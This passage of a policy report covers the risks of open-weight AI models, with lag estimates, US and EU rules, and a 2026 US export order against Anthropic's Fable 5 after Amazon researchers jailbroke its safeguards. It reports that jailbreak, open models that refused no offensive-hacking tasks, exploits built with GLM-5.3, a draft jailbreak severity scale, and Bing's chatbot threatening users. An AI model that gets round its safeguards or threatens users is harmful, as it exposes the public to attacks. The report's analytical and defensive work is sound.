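The trial's models were also soon outdated. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and for most of the trial their highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index was o3, at about 147. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158. The trial's models were about a year old when the dispute over Claude Fable 5 led to a US government order in June 2026. Hong and colleagues had warned that their results might not fairly estimate the worst case.

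### How soon an open model catches up

Whether restricting one model would prevent much harm depends on how soon people can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Researchers estimate this by measuring how long ago the best closed models, which are available only through hosted access, performed as well as today's best open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate for computer attacks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same leading open model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026.

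| Estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Computer attacks | About 4 months |
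| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates put the lag at months rather than years, but differ on whether it is shrinking, partly because the tests differ. AISI's short tasks each check one skill, while its simulated attacks require a model to get through a company network in dozens of steps. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they include no active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

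Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside companies whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

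A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI describes the four-month lag it measured as a gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In April 2026 two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, before those jumps, and CAISI found it well below the strongest American models. If open models need a year to repeat the April jumps, the lag will grow, but AISI said its figures could not predict whether that would happen.

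The open models that AISI tested were cheaper to run and had few working safeguards. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Building working attacks is much closer to real harm than scoring well on a benchmark, although the researchers were specialists and did not attack anyone.

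A regulator who kept a leading closed model off the market could expect to delay hackers by perhaps half a year, which might still be long enough for defenders to fix the most important flaws. There is much less evidence about biology. AISI cautioned that its results apply only to cyberattacks, and a similar lag on biology questions would not show how much either model helps someone in a laboratory.

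## First government decisions on model weights, from 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which required a study of open-weight models but did not restrict them. Section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for weights). It also had to perform well at a seriously dangerous task, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify to do so.

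Another section required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later American proposals adopted that figure as a proxy threshold.

The study fell to NTIA, which received 332 comments and reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not settle the question either way.

### NTIA's three comparisons

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each of three alternatives: similar models with closed weights, other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and open models that people can already download.

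In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with a search engine, 13 with the best hosted model, 15 with the best existing open model and 17 with a new open model. The new model adds seven, four or two successes, depending on the comparison. Since NTIA required all three comparisons, the smallest increase effectively determines the result. Five such releases could add ten successes without any of them adding more than two. NTIA warned that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another, but its test does not measure the cumulative increase.

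NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. The available evidence could not support that claim, because OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 could have detected only very large effects. NTIA had better support for its observation that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill. On computer attacks, it noted that criminals already had free hacking tools and might not bother to change their methods to use a model. It thought that in the near term models might help attackers most with phishing, the writing of messages that trick people into giving up passwords.

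So "insufficient evidence" covered some risks that researchers had tested a little and others that nobody had tested. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that no published study had measured how much a model deliberately trained on virology papers would help someone make a weapon. It also knew of no published test of this kind on the specialised AI tools that biologists use to design molecules. Some of those tools have only a few hundred million parameters, too few to meet the order's definition.

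### A plan to wait and watch

NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. Officials would list the risks that open models might pose, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and write down possible responses in advance. When an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting. It might require a licence before release, allow only hosted access, or leave the weights unrestricted and control something else, such as the physical materials for a weapon.

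The main early warning would come from closed models, because open models tend to match them later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. It also wanted the leading closed models to be audited, with compulsory audits if necessary.

The government would bear the burden of proof under this plan, and the standard was high. NTIA said restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", and that officials should consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. In terms of the break-even rule, "substantially" multiplies the lost benefit by some number *k* greater than one:

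*p* × *m* × *H* > *k* × *B*

NTIA did not define "substantially." If it means threefold, the break-even probability of real uplift in the earlier invented example rises from 4% to 12%. One could also argue for the opposite adjustment, holding a model back for testing at probabilities well below 4%, because nobody can undo a release.

The plan's main weakness is that the evidence might arrive too late, as NTIA admitted. The lag between hosted and open models partly addresses this. Based on AISI's estimates for hacking, officials would have four to seven months to act if a danger first appeared in a hosted model, but no advance warning if it first appeared in an open one. The United States usually takes about six months just to put into effect an export control that it has already agreed with its allies, and the control on intrusion software took nearly eight years.

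The agency also argued that a ban would cut off evidence, since outside researchers learn about models by working with the weights. That is a real drawback of a ban, but a weaker objection to a staged release, in which vetted researchers get the weights first. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter lists staged release as an option. It also notes that some commenters objected on constitutional grounds that weights, like encryption code in the 1990s, might be protected speech. NTIA did not discuss legal authority in detail, and the only existing statute it suggested for a restriction was the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress had repealed six years earlier.

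NTIA said the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of these risks, and it left most of the thresholds for others to set. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had called for the study.

### Six questions about a threat

Much of the vocabulary of this debate came from a paper by 25 researchers and advocates, several of whom worked for organisations that build or host open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for anyone claiming that open models make a particular kind of misuse worse:

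1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and his co-authors applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. A study of biological weapons, for instance, identified a threat but gave no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models have increased the danger.

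They also worked through two examples themselves. The first was the use of AI to find flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk to be low because they knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, attackers had long had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws.

The second example was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images existed before open image models, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000. But open models let people with no skill make them of a specific person, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk, but they thought trying to stop the models from spreading was generally hopeless because people had copies that could run on a phone. They preferred to target versions tailored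 for abuse and the sites that carried the images. Here *p* was close to certain and *m*, for a restriction on weights, was close to zero.

The sixth step proved valuable for the first example. The low estimate assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The attacks that Epoch AI's researchers built from Firefox's security fixes in October 2026 do not prove the assumption false, but they are reason enough to recheck a judgement from early 2024 before relying on it.

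The framework was presented as a way to assess risk, not as a complete guide to deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also does not specify who must complete the six steps. It favours release if critics must complete them before the government can act, and caution if developers must complete them before publishing.

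### The California veto

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, raised the practical question of who had to supply the evidence. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so it included a rough marginal-risk test.

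The bill made allowance for developers losing control of open models. It would have required them to be able to shut down only the models they directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a model would have taken on the duties for the new version. Below that amount, the duties would have stayed with the original developer, who would have had to consider before release what others might do cheaply with the weights, such as stripping out the model's safeguards, which costs far less than $10 million.

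Supporters thought SB 1047 was modest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of it amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That is a fair description of the paperwork, but the bill also imposed a duty of reasonable care, and a developer that could not meet that duty would have had to withhold its model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, and that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but insisted that any law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

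His criticism of the proxy was sound, though it is a reason to cover more models rather than fewer. His point about settings is reasonable for a hosted model in a hospital, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot know where people will use it. He asked for an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing but did not say what finding would justify a law. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

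### How much evidence to demand

People who agreed on little else supported Newsom's demand for evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understood the marginal risks of AI. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, made the more limited argument that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They also called for research on marginal risk and for incident reporting.

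Good arguments support this position. A restriction on weights immediately burdens researchers and small companies, and specialists have been confidently wrong before. Louis Freeh's warning about encryption and wiretaps, for example, did not come true for more than a decade. A rule written before anyone understands a danger may also restrict the wrong thing, as the first American proposal on intrusion software did.

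The main reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), accepted that evidence matters but argued that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since the documents may turn up in court. Governments may therefore wait a long time for companies to volunteer such evidence.

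Casper and his co-authors also warned against being reassured by a good safety record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights nearly 40% of the time, so Challenger's record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

They compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and pointed out that five of Bommasani's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. The five should have disclosed those ties. But the comparison with tobacco is weak for model weights. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to cancer, and the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. By 2024 researchers had run only a few small trials of uplift, and people with no financial interest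 could find them unconvincing.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain weights. *Process* rules govern how they do it, such as a duty to register a large model, assess its risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and cost little. They listed 15 such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for studying AI.

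The two sides therefore agree more than their language suggests. Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence for highly committal policies, and most of the policies Casper's group wanted were not highly committal. They differ more over whether disclosure should be compulsory. Neither paper covers what a regulator should do when a developer has completed every assessment, the results are ambiguous and the developer is about to release the weights.

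In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence may produce useless or unnecessary rules, while waiting may leave a society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. As partial solutions, the report pointed to deciding in advance which findings would trigger which safeguards, and to requiring developers to give evidence of safety before release. Only the second moves the burden of providing evidence to the developer from whoever would otherwise have to produce the findings.

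California ended up somewhere in between. On the day of his veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report held that evidence should go beyond harms that have already happened and could include modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and the history of other industries. The group recommended public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting accidents, all of which are process rules in Casper's sense.

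The demand for evidence had become similar to this. Li had signed Bommasani's article in 2024. According to the references in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Chayes and Cuéllar joined her as authors of the version that *Science* published in 2025. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same proxy he had criticised. A poor proxy does less damage in a disclosure law, since a developer covered by mistake only has to do extra paperwork.

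### What the triggers caught

Governments in Washington and Brussels had meanwhile made their own choices.

| Measure | Trigger | What it meant for open weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care before release | Veto, September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations, closed weights only | No control | BIS dropped it in May 2025 |
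| US AI Action Plan | None | Federal encouragement | Policy since July 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Enforcement since August 2026 |

A developer can estimate the computing used to train a language model from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, and the other is the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text used in training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

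Llama 3.1, the largest open model Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold but well below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released that December, rivalled the leading closed models on many tests. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. Like key length, training compute was easy for officials to check, but technical progress kept changing how much capability a given amount implied. NTIA had noticed the same problem with parameter counts, since a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat an older Llama with 70 billion on several tests.

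The Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 mainly to control exports of AI chips, was the first American export control on model weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, exporters would have needed a licence to send closed weights above the threshold to any country. BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of close allies and refused the rest. An exception would have let companies based in the United States and some allied countries send their own weights to most places without a licence.

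BIS had no measurement of how much AI helps non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025, FR Tracker) relies on government assessments that AI had "the potential" to help them do so and that it "may" lower the barriers. Six months earlier, another agency in the same department had found the evidence too weak to restrict open weights. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given the different burdens the controls would have imposed. Companies with closed models were already guarding their weights, so an export control would have burdened them little, while a control on open weights would have stopped people from doing something useful that they did every day.

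BIS left open weights uncontrolled because of the government's "present assessment of the balance of risks and benefits", according to a summary by the law firm Milbank, *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025). It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was a new form of the foreign availability argument, since nobody gains much by stealing weights that are worse than the ones they can download. It also meant that each better open model would exempt more closed ones. As with other software, a company could have avoided the licence by publishing its weights.

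In May 2025, just before companies had to begin complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It cited the burden on American companies and the offence to countries that the rule had put in a lower tier, but no new evidence that the weights were less dangerous.

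The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further and promoted open models. It argued that they help start-ups and academics, and that American ones could become a global standard, which would matter in the competition with China. It let developers decide whether to release weights. The plan also warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it told CAISI to test for them, but it did not specify what test result would change the policy on open weights. In June 2026 another executive order expanded the government's voluntary oversight of advanced models but did not introduce licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

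The European Union puts more of the burden of proof on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it must support the argument with evidence, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do, which addresses part of Newsom's objection.

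Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, though they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models, whether open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release them.

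A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties and allows some comparisons with other models. A developer can skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks are already known to be acceptable. It need not meet the Code's standard for protecting weights from theft if a more capable model is available for download, much as in the Diffusion Rule. The Code also says that safeguards should suit the way a developer releases its model, and mentions attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, a hard requirement for open-weight developers to meet.

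Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall cannot reach copies people have already downloaded, so most of the protection for open weights has to come from the developer's assessment before release.

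## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the United States government told Anthropic that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. This was in effect a recall, about seven weeks before the European Commission gained its power to recall AI models. The shutdown took only hours because Anthropic had not published the weights of either model and customers could use them only through hosted access.

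### A letter to one company

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had filters that blocked many requests about hacking, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected.

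On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

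The letter was an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice from BIS that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. Unlike an addition to the public control list, it takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and does not bind competitors that sell the same thing. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

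Lutnick required a licence to export either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

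### What the bypass showed

Amazon's report was not public, so outsiders had to rely on people who had read it, most of whom had a stake in the outcome.

Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration, and that the software flaws Fable 5 found were minor, already known, and ones other public models could also find.

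Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail, reporting that many weaker models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

This is a marginal-risk argument, and it comes from the company with the most to lose if people reject it. But Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the tests, so they could easily have exposed a false claim.

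Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the report in the first days. She had spent years helping the United States renegotiate the control on intrusion software, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that this should never have led to an export control. Anthropic had chosen her and sent her the report, although she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). Her reading is useful, but it is one expert's opinion, and she already believed from the intrusion-software dispute that such controls hurt defenders.

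The government's supporters described the jailbreak as much more serious. Rozenshtein records that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the jailbreak had given access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Nobody published evidence for either claim, and Anthropic's tests, if accurate, contradict both.

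Anthropic and the administration disagreed partly because they were comparing different things. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had produced for Amazon's researchers with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, which compares the underlying models without their safeguards. Anthropic did not dispute that comparison, and described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both sides were arguing about marginal risk, and each could have been right about its own comparison.

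Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether a minor jailbreak meant that a serious one was coming. Amazon's report convinced officials that it did, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic answered that government and outside testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also expected someone to find one eventually.

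Thousands of hours of testing can still miss a serious risk. If testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per 1,000 hours of trying, which a hundred people working ten hours a day would reach on the first day. Most of them would be less skilled than the testers, and Anthropic was watching for such attempts. Amazon's finding, however, was weak evidence that a serious jailbreak was close. Anthropic had said at the launch that minor jailbreaks were possible on every model in the industry, so everyone should have expected such a finding whether or not a serious one was close.

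Waiting was also less valuable for a hosted model than it would have been for open weights. If a serious jailbreak had appeared, Anthropic could have switched the model off that evening, as it did on June 12. The release was not fully reversible, because attackers would have kept any flaws they had already found, but a shutdown could have prevented most of the future harm. The benefit lost by waiting, *B*, included nearly three weeks without the model for everyone using it to repair software.

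### The government's own evaluation

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. A congresswoman asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He also said BIS had not put the order through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

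Neither BIS nor CAISI appears to have published an evaluation that explains the order. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, which left officials very little time to check a technical report against other models. They may have relied on earlier testing, since the government had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But if that testing had revealed an unacceptable risk, it is hard to see why nobody objected to the release.

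There may have been another reason for the order. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That fear fits poorly with a report about minor software flaws and better with a claim that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) mentions this claim with caution in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. It came from a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter.

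Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. They told Fox Business that the company had brushed off their concerns, which people close to it denied. A developer's attitude matters to the risk of a hosted model, because the safeguards are only as good as the developer's willingness to repair them, but it isn't evidence of how much the model adds to an attacker's ability. A harder problem was that the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the company was fighting the label in court. Without a published evaluation, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was based on risk or on hostility to the company.

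### Twelve questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, which tests and reports lay behind it, and who had prepared them. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, what would lead the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

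In their fifth question, they asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated them all by the same standard. Commerce could have answered by producing a test in which Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, did something dangerous that the others could not. If officials had not tested the other models, they could not know Fable 5's marginal risk, which is the risk it added beyond that of the other models.

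The members asked for a reply by June 26, but Commerce does not seem to have published one. Kessler later addressed the question about interagency review in testimony and partly answered the one about who had done the evaluation. He did not name a threshold that a model must cross before BIS restricts it.

Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, thought the real gap was that the government had published no standard for which test results lead to which restrictions, although CAISI was already testing leading models. A government can restrict a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do, or because it has a sensitive capability at all. The first approach keeps controls rare but requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to administer and could cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer saw a serious case for the second approach, because nobody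 can take a capability back once it has spread. That argument is much stronger for restricting open weights than for restricting a service that Anthropic could switch off.

### Whether using a model is an export

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

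The second provision fits the order oddly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. Lutnick also did not identify a military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The government could defend the wider coverage by saying that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Canada, but he can also pose as an American, and the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

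A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner typed a question and got an answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control.

| Supposed export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get such answers | Most answers are harmless |
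| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

The order makes the most sense on the third reading, but that reading has the weakest legal support. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

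The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving people access to it starts to look like giving them the technology. The Harvard essay replies that sharing object code isn't a controlled release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, and that the same should hold for access to a model. That is a reasonable reading of the rules, though distillation may be a far more practical way to copy a technology than reconstructing source code.

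If Anthropic had published the weights, they would probably have fallen outside the export regulations altogether.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. It employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada, and it claimed that losing Fable 5 did it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, its chief executive said the government might do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. Congress has barred most challenges to the evidence behind an export control, but a court can still decide whether BIS exceeded its powers. Legion argued that using a hosted model is not a release, but no judge ruled on that argument. Legion dropped the suit after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported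 on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

### The terms of withdrawal

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Listed organisations could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them, all American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which is understandable because officials knew exactly who would have it.

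On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. This matched Moussouris's prediction that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders, but she had also said that no meaningful fix was possible.

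Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government forced it offline. But their opinion is public only through Anthropic, which did not give their test results.

The withdrawal is poor evidence that the risk had fallen. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, blocking the technique barely hindered attackers. Officials may have decided that they had overreacted, or may have got the promises they wanted. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government tests. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the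 licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls during the encryption dispute, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is ever permanent. He also warned that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as they had with encryption, but he did not propose a better rule.

### A scale for jailbreaks

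Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with several companies, including Amazon. In the early version that Anthropic published, assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it works for
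- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

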